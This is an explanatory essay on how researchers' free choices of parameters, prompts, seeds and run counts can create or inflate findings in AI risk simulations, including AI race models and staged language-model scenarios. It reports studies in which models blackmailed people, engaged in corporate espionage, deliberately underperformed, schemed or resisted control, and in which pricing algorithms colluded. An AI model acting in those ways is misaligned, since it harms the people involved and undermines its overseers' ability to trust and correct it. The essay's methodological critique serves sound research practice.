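# Researcher degrees of freedom in tuning parameters of AI safety simulations

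## What are researcher degrees of freedom, and where do they arise in simulations of AI risk?

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in designing, running, analysing and reporting a study that researchers could reasonably have made differently. Every empirical study involves some. A psychologist, for example, decides how many people to recruit, which answers to discard as careless and which background variables to adjust for, and another competent psychologist might choose differently and get a different result. The term comes from psychology, but the problem is at least as serious in research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that research relies on simulations, such as models of races between AI developers, artificial markets in which pricing algorithms compete, and written scenarios in which a language model has the chance to blackmail somebody. Researchers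 choose the settings of these simulations, and often nothing outside the study determines what those settings should be.

### Where the idea comes from

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which conditions (versions of an experiment) to compare. Researchers rarely make all these decisions beforehand. They try several combinations and report the one that "worked", which usually means the one that reached statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

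To show how far this can go, Simmons and colleagues set out to find evidence for something false. They played undergraduates either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, asked for their birth dates, and reported that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). The data were real and the test was legitimate, but their short write-up omitted important details. The study had 34 students, not 20, because some heard a third song. The students answered a dozen questions, of which the researchers reported only two. The researchers checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without having decided when to stop. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was .33. In a separate computer exercise, they combined four common freedoms of this sort and got at least one significant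 result in 60.7% of samples that contained no effect.

This requires only an ambiguous decision and a researcher who would like a positive result, not dishonesty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance, and had considered it about as serious as jaywalking. The scale of the damage became clearer in 2015, when a large collaboration repeated published psychology studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats.

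*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that researcher degrees of freedom are a problem even for a researcher who runs only one analysis. Let y be the data, T the test and φ the analyst's choices about exclusions, transformations and comparisons. An analyst who fixes φ before seeing any data computes T(y; φ). An analyst who tries many versions and reports the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)), which is widely recognised as fishing. Gelman and Loken were worried about T(y; φ(y)), where the analyst runs a single test but chooses it after looking at the data, and would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the analyst would have run the same test on any data, so it is misleading here too, even though the analyst didn't search through many tests for the best result.

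Gelman and Loken give the example of a study testing whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem when it is about health care than when it is about the military. Researchers could count a difference found only among men as support for their theory, since men might be more ideological, or one found only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. Gelman and Loken regretted the spread of the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they ran only one analysis take it as an accusation and conclude that it cannot apply to them.

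The same thing can easily happen with a simulation. Suppose a team simulates a race between AI developers at two levels of disaster risk, sees no difference in behaviour, decides that the higher level was too low to matter and raises it. The decision is sensible, but the team would have left the setting alone if the first run had shown a difference, so the setting in the paper depends on the results.

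The problem can also arise without significance tests, which simulation papers often do not use. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) points out that selective reporting also inflates effect sizes (how large a difference is) and measures of predictive accuracy.

### Confirmatory and exploratory work

Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed in advance, while exploratory research looks for patterns that suggest a hypothesis. Science needs both, but problems arise when a paper presents an exploratory finding as though it were confirmatory.

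Gelman and Loken's essay, published in American Scientist as *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), gives a good example. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large and significant link between political extremism and a tendency to see shades of grey as black or white. Instead of publishing, they fixed the protocol and the analysis before gathering a large new sample. Based on their first estimate, the second study had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but the result was p = .59.

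The line between exploring and testing is harder to draw in simulations. *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2022) covers simulations that compare statistical methods, but its description fits most simulation work. Researchers proceed in rounds, each using freshly simulated data and building on the round before. Because the last round uses new data, it can look like a proper test even though the earlier rounds shaped its settings. Pawel and colleagues think that one careful confirmatory simulation, its design justified by reasons from outside the simulation, is often worth more than a series that researchers have tweaked along the way.

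### Three families of simulation

A simulation is a process that a researcher specifies and then runs to see the result. In *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) note that researchers never fully know how real-world processes generate a dataset, but in a simulation they construct the generating mechanism themselves. They call this control "something of a mixed blessing", since somebody then has to choose every part of the mechanism. Sometimes theory or measurement supplies a value. A setting that neither of them fixes is a free parameter, and the researcher has to pick its value. A simulation's operating point is the set of values at which researchers run it and report its result.

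Simulations of AI risk have many free parameters because they mostly concern events that have not happened or that leave little data. These simulations fall roughly into three families.

Equation and game models describe the players and their payoffs mathematically. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race in which developers work through W rounds towards a final prize B. A developer that follows safety procedures bears a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. One that skips them avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The probability of disaster is p_r if it never takes precautions. In any round, it also has a probability p_fo of being caught and earning nothing for that round. The fastest developer collects a smaller benefit b along the way. A population of Z simulated players tends to copy the strategies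 that earn more, and β sets how strongly.

Han and colleagues produced their main results with c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, β = 0.1 and Z = 100. With these values, cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, and winning is worth 2,500 times the benefit from a single round. They could hardly have measured these values, since they turned to a model because data on the race were hard to get. A later paper on the same game, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), calls the speed advantage "a free parameter".

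Small learning algorithms start without a strategy and learn one by trial and error in an artificial environment. Much of this work tests whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The usual program is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every reward. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) simulates two such sellers that choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. Three numbers govern how each seller learns: the learning rate α (how far a new result shifts the estimate), the exploration rate ε (how often it tries something at random) and the discount factor γ (how much future profit counts). Simulations of model collapse, in which models degrade after training on the output of earlier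 models, also belong to this family.

Staged scenarios put a language model into a written situation with fictional people, messages and goals, and ask it to act. The best known come from the AI company Anthropic's report on "agentic misalignment", which is partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). When Anthropic gave models some autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals, models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do things like blackmail or corporate espionage. *History Anchors* (2026) uses 100 scenarios, each with a record of three earlier actions that the authors wrote, and measures how often a model's next choice is unsafe.

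| Family | What the researcher runs | Typical free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equation and game models | Players with simple strategies in a game with stated payoffs | Cost of safety, speed gained without it, size of the prize, number of rounds, probability of disaster, probability of getting caught, strength of imitation |
| Small learning algorithms | Programs that learn by trial and error in an artificial market or similar environment | Learning rate, exploration rate and how fast it decays, discount factor, range and spacing of prices |
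| Staged scenarios | A language model that responds to a fictional situation | Wording of the prompt, amount of context, model version, sampling temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), limits on the length of its reasoning |

The wording of a prompt, in the last row, is a parameter in a slightly loose sense, because it is not a number and has no natural scale for varying it.

### Parameters, structure and luck

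Structural choices determine what a model contains, so they can rule out some answers whatever values its parameters take. Han and colleagues allowed three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and one that starts safe and then copies the opponent. They noted that others were possible but kept to three for simplicity. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play an AI race and so belongs to two of the families, takes its theoretical benchmark from a model with these four strategies. In that benchmark, the most common strategy is "always unsafe" when the maximum risk of a setback is 0.10, the copier that starts unsafe at 0.60, and the copier that starts safe at 0.90. Changing the risk parameter therefore changes the answer, but no parameter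 value could have produced the answer at 0.60 with the 2019 list of strategies, which didn't include a copier that starts unsafe.

Some structural choices are easy to miss because nearly everyone makes them the same way. Most simulated markets give all sellers identical learning settings, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes this as a key assumption that earlier studies rarely discussed, although collusion depends heavily on it. The timing of price changes is another such choice. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), hardly any collusion appeared when sellers seldom changed their prices at the same moment. In staged scenarios, structural choices include which actions the model can take and whether it sees any consequences. *History Anchors* records a single stated choice per scenario, so a model cannot act, see the result and reconsider.

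Han and colleagues checked several structural choices in their race model. They report that their results hold with more than two developers and when a disaster also hurts the other participants.

Researchers also choose the random seed and the number of runs. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it fixes every "random" event that follows. With few runs, a difference can appear under one seed but not another. A researcher could pick the seed that gives the result they want, or keep adding runs until a difference appears and then stop. Pawel and colleagues list both as questionable practices. They also list a subtler problem, which is rerunning a study at a larger size with the same seed. The larger dataset then contains the old data, so the rerun is not an independent check.

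The number of runs varies widely between papers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses 10,000 simulated races for each pairing that involves a copying strategy, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* averages 100 independent runs. *History Anchors* calls the model once for each combination of model, scenario and condition, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but they wouldn't show whether the other choices are sound. For example, simulating 10,000 races gives a very precise average payoff for the race as specified, but no evidence that the prize is the right size.

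### Why simulation leaves more room than an experiment on people

Like a psychologist running an experiment, a simulation researcher chooses the task and the analysis, but also designs the participants and the world they live in. Pawel and colleagues showed how this extra freedom can change a result. They invented a prediction method that they did not expect to beat the standard method it modified. In their preregistered simulation, it performed almost identically to the standard method and no better than plain logistic regression. Then, without changing the method, they added a non-linear effect to the simulated data and made fewer of the variables relevant, and under some conditions the method now beat logistic regression.

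Researchers also still have to make choices in the analysis. They often have a second language model grade the responses of the first, and they must choose how to word the grading instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of these instructions with the same grader. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Across the six models in the study, most of the variation came from surface rewording of instructions that were supposed to be equivalent.

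Experiments on people leave plenty of room for choice, but Vaccaro points out that recruitment, payment, ethical review and time limit how many versions anyone can try. Standard machine learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to choose. Experiments on language models are easy to rerun and also leave many choices open. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who say one such experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". A small race model needs only computer time. Discarded attempts also usually leave no trace, so a paper can present one prompt without mentioning the dozens tried before it.

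Because simulations are easy to rerun, researchers can also expose the problem by reporting every run. Vaccaro ran 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an arbitrary number they have just seen. On the experiment's index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The language models scored anywhere from below zero to above 1.0, depending on the version.

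## How can tuning for a visible difference create or inflate a finding?

Suppose a team sees no difference in results between two levels of disaster risk and raises the higher level until a difference appears. How much this matters depends on what the adjustment changed and what the team then claims.

Some notation makes this easier to work out. Let f be the average outcome of the simulation over a very large number of runs, for instance the share of developers who skip safety procedures. Let θ (theta) be the operating point, here meaning every setting that the two conditions share. The effect of the treatment is then

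D(θ) = f(treatment, θ) − f(control, θ)

D can vary with θ, but papers tend to report it as a single number that belongs to the treatment. Researchers can only estimate D(θ) from a finite number of runs, so each estimate equals D(θ) plus random error.

A team that keeps adjusting a simulation until a difference appears may have found a setting where the random error happened to be large, or where the effect is real but larger than at other settings. The effect may also go in the expected direction at that setting but in the opposite direction at others. Or the team may have moved the two treatment levels so far apart that almost any effect would show.

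### Selecting a lucky error

Suppose a treatment does nothing, so that D(θ) = 0 everywhere, and a team tries 20 settings, with fresh random numbers for each, testing each one at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With five settings the chance is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. Twenty settings is not a lot, since combining five values of one parameter with four of another already produces that many.

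Teams that don't use significance tests have the same problem if they keep the setting with the largest difference. If an outcome occurs about half the time and each condition gets 200 runs, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is 5 percentage points. Across 20 settings, the largest random error averages nearly 1.9 standard errors, so the team would typically report an effect of about 9 points for a treatment that has no effect.

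Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true difference is 5 points, again with 200 runs per condition. An estimate must be at least 9.8 points from zero to reach significance, so every significant estimate is at least nearly double the size of the true difference. About 17% of attempts reach significance, and their estimates average about 12.5 points, 2.5 times the true difference. Pawel and colleagues add that when a simulation has too few runs, the differences it detects are also more likely to have the wrong sign.

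Published research seems to contain a lot of this exaggeration. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) note in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* that when several large projects repeated studies in psychology and economics, the effects averaged only about half the published size. Selective publication by journals probably accounts for part of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone.

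This problem is easy to fix in a simulation. The team can rerun the chosen setting with a new seed and report only the new runs, which do not benefit from the luck that got the setting chosen.

### Selecting the operating point

Even if the team had unlimited computer time, making random error negligible, its choice of θ could still make an effect look large or small.

A logistic model illustrates this. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and large negative values mean that the event is rare. Suppose a treatment always adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of some unsafe action, and the other settings determine the log-odds in the control condition.

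| Log-odds, control → treatment | Rate under control | Rate under treatment | Difference in points | Ratio of rates | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 → −3 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 | about 570 |
| −2 → −1 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 | about 105 |
| −0.5 → 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 | 1.6 | about 60 |
| 3 → 4 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.03 | about 570 |

The last column gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result. The odds ratio is about 2.7 in every row, so the treatment is equally strong by that measure, but its effect in percentage points is eight times as large in the third row as in the first. A small shift of δ in the log-odds changes a probability p by roughly δ × p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. A team that adjusts its scenario until the conditions visibly differ will therefore tend to end up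 with probabilities near 0.5.

The team can also choose which measure to report. It could truthfully say that the same treatment "more than doubles" the rate of the unsafe action at the rare end, or that it raises the rate by 24 points in the middle.

Tuning for the largest difference also biases the reported effect upward. Suppose the situations that matter in practice have different values of θ, and π(θ) is the share with each value. The average effect is the sum of π(θ)D(θ) over those values. The team instead reports the largest D(θ) it could find, and the maximum over those situations is never lower than their average. If nine real situations in ten resemble the first row of the table and one in ten resembles the third, the average effect is about 5 points, but a team that tuned for the largest difference would report 24.

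The tuned setting in this example is realistic, because some real situations are like it. Using a simulation in which the researcher has only one number, θ, left to choose, Sauer and colleagues distinguish a realistic setting, which matches some real case, from a "practically relevant" set of values, which must have roughly the same distribution as the real cases to which the conclusions should apply. They cite reviews which found, for example, that simulations of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) often included more studies than real meta-analyses usually do. They also warn that if a paper does not specify which cases it is about, readers may assume it covers a wider range than it does.

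Researchers often have reasons to prefer the settings that give the largest effect. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a proposal for reforming statistical simulations, describes the pressure on people who invent a method to show it at its best, and warns that simulations introducing new methods may favour data on which those methods do well. In AI safety, researchers are often drawn to settings that produce a striking example. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) describes a contest in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, invited people to submit cases of AI agents misbehaving. One of the contest's eight criteria was "viral potential". Others required the misbehaviour to be plausible and to arise without contrived prompts, which limited how far entrants could push a scenario. Even so, the winning entries are a sample of the most striking settings people could find, so they don't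 show how common such behaviour is.

### Selecting the direction

In the logistic example, the treatment always shifts the outcome in the same direction. The direction may vary when the treatment interacts with another setting, meaning that its effect depends on that setting's value.

Here is an invented case. News about rivals' progress makes developers who are behind cut corners 20 points more often, and makes developers who are ahead cut corners 10 points less often. If θ is the share of developers who are ahead, the overall effect of the news is

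D(θ) = 20(1 − θ) − 10θ = 20 − 30θ

News makes the race more dangerous when fewer than two thirds of developers are ahead and safer when more are. One team could set θ = 0.3 and report an 11-point increase in danger, while another could set θ = 0.9 and report a 7-point decrease. Both results would hold however many times the teams repeated the simulation at the same settings.

In one machine learning experiment, a small change to the values tried during tuning reversed which of two methods came out ahead. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) compares two optimisers, which are procedures for adjusting a neural network's weights during training, on a language model. The researchers tuned the learning rate (here, the size of each adjustment) by trying a list of values. Nesterov came out ahead with the list 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, while Heavy Ball did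 with the list 10, 20, 30, 40, even though the longer list includes all four of those values. Either list would look unremarkable in a paper, and the researchers ran each combination of optimiser and list ten times, so neither conclusion depended on a single lucky run.

Experiments on people give the best evidence of how common such reversals are, because two large projects had many teams design a study of the same question. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), 15 teams independently prepared materials to test five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. The project randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. The teams' skill in designing materials explained almost none of the variation.

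For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 teams to each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each team decided how to create competition and what to count as moral. About half measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity to another participant. About 400 people took part in each experiment, 18,123 in all. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.09 standard deviations. But the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, even when every team's data were analysed the same way. Four designs gave clearly significant negative effects and one a clearly significant positive effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about three in ten designs have a positive true effect. The teams had also rated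 the quality of each other's designs, and the ratings were almost unrelated to the results.

None of these teams was trying to get a particular answer. A researcher who preferred one answer and tried several designs could choose from real, repeatable effects in both directions. Simulation results may well vary at least as much, since researchers choose more of the set-up.

 

### Spacing the treatment levels

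Researchers also choose the levels of the treatment. If the outcome rises linearly with the treatment, doubling the gap between the low and high levels doubles the difference in outcome, although the effect of each unit of treatment stays the same. A team widens this gap when it raises its higher level of disaster risk until behaviour changes. The team may be right that developers respond to risk, but the size of the difference mostly reflects how far apart it set the levels.

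Standardised measures do not solve this. Suppose a small gap between the levels shifts the average outcome by half a standard deviation. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, the treatment then explains about 6% of the variation in the outcome. If the team makes the gap four times as wide, the shift is two standard deviations and the treatment explains 50%. A reader could easily conclude from the first figure that risk hardly matters and from the second that it dominates. Variance-based indices, which divide the variation in a simulation's output among its inputs, depend on the chosen ranges in the same way.

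Sometimes the position of the parameter levels being compared matters more than the distance between them. For example, simulated developers might cut corners whenever that gives them a higher payoff, which it does only when the risk of disaster is below 40%. Comparing risks of 35% and 45% would then give the largest possible difference, since everyone cuts corners at 35% and nobody does at 45%. Comparing 50% and 90% would give no difference. Plotting the results for many risk levels would reveal the threshold, which is more useful than either comparison.

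### Why more runs only deal with random error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In the earlier example, going from 200 runs per condition to 20,000 reduces it from 5 points to 0.5. A true difference of 5 points is then measured as between 4 and 6 about 95% of the time. False positives still occur in 5% of tests at any number of runs, but they are now only about 1 point, so a reader who checks the effect size can dismiss them.

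Extra runs don't fix the other problems, because they only bring the estimate closer to D(θ) at the θ and treatment levels that the team selected. They can also make an unrepresentative result look more convincing. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that modellers can get any p-value they like by setting the number of runs, as long as the true difference isn't exactly zero. Their example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Its developers compared three formulas for how lobsters hunt, using nearly 24,000 runs, and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but concluded from the output that the choice of formula had little effect. White and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter and then reporting the size of the difference.

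Holzmeister and colleagues offer a way to put the two kinds of uncertainty side by side. Let σ be the random error of one study and τ the standard deviation of the true effect across reasonable designs. They define

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

which is the factor by which to multiply a study's standard error if its conclusion is about the general question and not just about one design. Across 11 estimates, the median H for differences in design was 3.36. For differences in the population that researchers sampled, it was only 1.08. The design figure comes entirely from the two many-team projects described above, so it is a rough guide at best.

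Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% prior chance of being true and a study has a 90% chance of detecting it if it is. If design makes no difference (H = 1), a significant result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 88.5%. Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that with H = 2, the probability rises to only 49.2%. In a simulation, more runs reduce σ but not τ, so H increases. The paper's standard error keeps shrinking while the uncertainty about the general question barely changes.

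### How Pawel and colleagues made a useless method look good

Pawel, Kook and Reeve's study of their invented prediction method shows several of these problems at work together. The method, called the adaptive importance elastic net (AINET), predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient has a disease. It modifies the elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients so that the model doesn't fit itself to chance patterns. The ordinary elastic net penalises all variables equally. AINET gives each variable j its own weight,

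w_j = 1 − IMP_j / (sum of all IMP)

where IMP_j is the variable's importance according to a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. More important variables therefore get a lighter penalty. This sounds sensible, but it changes very little. With 50 equally important variables, for example, every weight is 0.98.

The preregistered protocol compared AINET with four established methods (logistic regression, the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net and the random forest). It varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000, the share of people with the condition from 1% to 10%, the correlation between variables from 0 to 0.95, and the number of events per variable (people with the condition divided by the number of predictors) from 0.5 to 20. Excluding combinations that made no practical sense left 128 simulation settings. Each was repeated 2,000 times, with predictions tested on 10,000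 new cases each time. The main measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

The authors chose the number of repetitions to get a standard error of 0.0001 for the average Brier score. A pilot had given a worst-case variance of 0.2, so they needed 0.2 / (10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 repetitions. Random error was therefore small.

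AINET only matched the elastic net, and it lost to logistic regression in most of the 128 conditions. It beat the adaptive elastic net in nearly all conditions and the random forest in most, so even the honest results included some favourable comparisons. The authors then made three changes.

1. They changed the simulated data, and AINET now beat logistic regression when there was a non-linear effect, few relevant variables and few events per variable.
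2. They dropped the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still had little or no advantage over it. The excuse they suggest is that a fair comparison needs only one less flexible method, one more flexible method and one of similar flexibility.
3. They reported only the conditions with few events per variable. A researcher could defend this by saying that journals want short papers, or that the method had always been meant for data with many variables.

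Dropping the elastic net from the comparison was probably the most misleading step. AINET beat logistic regression on the new data, but the elastic net did about as well as AINET, so the advantage had little to do with AINET's new ingredient. Readers can't see this if the elastic net's results are left out. Omitting a control condition from an experiment on a language model can mislead in the same way. If a model behaves badly when its goal is under threat, a control condition without the threat might show that it behaves just as badly anyway.

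Pawel and colleagues include these changes in a list of 20 questionable practices. Seven concern design: not clearly defining the aim, the simulated data, the methods, the quantities of interest, the evaluation criteria or the handling of missing values, and not justifying the number of runs. Eight concern running the study, and all of them have plausible equivalents in simulations of AI risk.

| Practice, when done to get a desired result | A possible equivalent in a simulation of AI risk |
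|---|---|
| Changing the aim of the study | A study of whether models carry out blackmail becomes one of whether they consider it |
| Adapting the simulated data | Raising the prize in a race until the conditions separate |
| Adding or removing comparison methods | Leaving out a control condition that shows the same behaviour |
| Tuning some methods and not others | Refining the prompt for one condition and using a first draft for the other |
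| Choosing the evaluation criteria | Switching from how often harm occurs to how severe it is |
| Changing the rules for exclusions and missing values | Deciding afterwards whether a refusal counts as safe behaviour or as missing data |
| Choosing the number of runs | Stopping as soon as a difference appears |
| Choosing the random seed | Keeping the seed that gives the clearest result |

The other five concern reporting: justifying choices after the fact, reporting only favourable results, omitting the random error, not making the computation reproducible and describing the study in too little detail for others to repeat it. Pawel and colleagues regard most changes made during a study as harmless if the paper reports them, since trying different conditions is part of learning how a method works. Such changes become a serious problem when combined with selective reporting.

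### The case for tuning

Some tuning is good design. If a model never blackmails anyone in 500 runs of each condition, the experiment shows that blackmail is rare in that scenario, but it can't show whether the treatment makes it more likely. This is called a floor effect. A scenario in which the model always blackmails someone has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. A memory test that everyone passes can't show who has the better memory, so researchers who study people also adjust the difficulty of their tasks.

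Tuning can also cut costs. In the logistic example, moving from the rare end to the middle reduced the number of runs needed per condition from about 570 to about 60, which is a large saving when each run involves a long task for an expensive model. Unrealistic settings can also be useful. Sauer and colleagues mention simulations used to find the point at which a method breaks down, and safety researchers have good reason to look for the equivalent in an AI system.

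How much tuning can bias the finding depends heavily on what the team looks at while it tunes. The team could adjust the scenario using only the control condition, stop when the unsafe action occurs in, say, a third of runs, and then collect fresh data for both conditions. It would fix the setting before seeing the difference between conditions, so it could not choose a setting because chance had enlarged that difference or pushed it in a convenient direction. The setting might still be unrepresentative, and the difference in percentage points would still be near its largest, but the team could disclose both limitations and report the odds ratio as well.

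Researchers who work with language models often tune by reading outputs from all the conditions and rewriting the prompt. Vaccaro notes that this makes it harder to distinguish a pilot from a confirmatory experiment, so some researchers write rules in advance for what a pilot may change.

### Which claims survive tuning?

The claim that a behaviour can occur is the least affected by tuning, because one genuine instance is enough to support it, however long the researchers searched for it. But they do have to show that the instance is genuine. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist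 Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between trainers and a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

A prompt can do the same to a language model. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). In one experiment they describe, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers when correct ones might provide dangerous information, and it did. This is evidence that the model can underperform on purpose, but not that it would do so without the instruction.

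Evidence from outside the laboratory can help settle whether a behaviour is an artefact of the set-up. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of incidents involving deployed AI systems and finds examples of behaviours that researchers had mainly documented in experiments. It describes them as "real-world proofs of existence", which show that at least some models do these things in some circumstances.

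Tuning to avoid a floor or ceiling doesn't undermine the claim that one condition exceeds another if the effect has the same direction at every plausible setting, as in the logistic example. If the effect changes direction, the claim holds only on one side of the crossover. The team can't tell which case applies from a single operating point, so it needs to try other settings or have a strong theoretical reason to expect the same direction everywhere.

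Tuning almost completely undermines claims about how often a behaviour occurs. If a team adjusts a scenario until a model misbehaves in about 40% of runs, the team has largely chosen that figure. The figure can be useful for comparing models on the same scenario, but it has very little value as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general. To estimate that, researchers would need a sample of scenarios that resembles the situations in which people use the model.

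Predicting what will happen in the world requires everything that estimating a frequency does, and also a simulation whose structure resembles reality closely enough. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of behaviours that could contribute to humans losing control of AI, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole of the behaviour and was likely to generalise to real deployments. No study achieved a high rating for generalising to real deployments.

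Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. They stress that this is a judgment about the evidence, not a probability. Artificial settings might also understate the real risk. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation old. For the most dangerous behaviours, Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be impossible to achieve, because researchers could not responsibly create the realistic conditions it would require.

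## How much do AI race models depend on their payoffs and risk levels?

The race model of Han and colleagues has nine free parameters, but in a short race only two of them, the speed advantage and the risk of disaster, determine whether safe or unsafe development wins. Han and colleagues derived this algebraically, so it holds for a whole region of settings. Later experiments had people, and then language models, play a version of the same game. These experiments could test only a few settings, and their results depend partly on which ones.

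### How the race works

In each round, the two developers share the benefit b in proportion to their speeds (1 for safe, s for unsafe), and a safe developer also incurs the cost c. With the paper's values (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5), two safe developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if nobody gets caught. If only one is safe, that developer earns 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 and the unsafe rival, if not caught, earns 2.4. So if nobody gets caught, a developer earns more in any single round by being unsafe, whatever the rival does.

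Equally fast developers split the prize B. A safe developer takes W rounds to finish, while one that is always unsafe takes only W/s rounds but keeps its gains with probability 1 − p_r. When the prize is so large that the benefits from single rounds hardly matter, the average payoffs per round are roughly:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/2W | 0 |
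| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/2W |

Strategies then spread by imitation. A developer with payoff f_A compares itself with another whose payoff is f_B, and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

At β = 0, a developer is equally likely to copy another or not, whatever either earns. At high β, developers almost always copy whoever earns more. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, which either dies out or takes over the whole population. Han and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. In a large population, safe development has the advantage if a single safe newcomer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than a single unsafe newcomer is to take over a safe one. This happens when the two payoffs in the "always safe" row add up to more than the two in the "always unsafe" row.

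### Which results hold for whole regions?

Two thresholds follow from the table. Developers earn more if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe when B/2W exceeds (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safe development has the advantage in imitation when B/2W exceeds (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and gives everyone a higher payoff. Above 78%, safe development does both. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would get a higher payoff if all developers were safe. The model supports regulation to make developers safer only in this middle range.

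The prize, the number of rounds, the benefit and the cost all cancel out. The arbitrary-looking prize of 10,000 hardly affects this conclusion, as long as it is large compared with what developers earn along the way. The speed advantage, s, matters much more. The middle region runs from 9% to 70% at s = 1.1, and from 67% to 89% at s = 3. A disaster risk of 50% would therefore justify regulation at s = 1.1 but not at s = 3.

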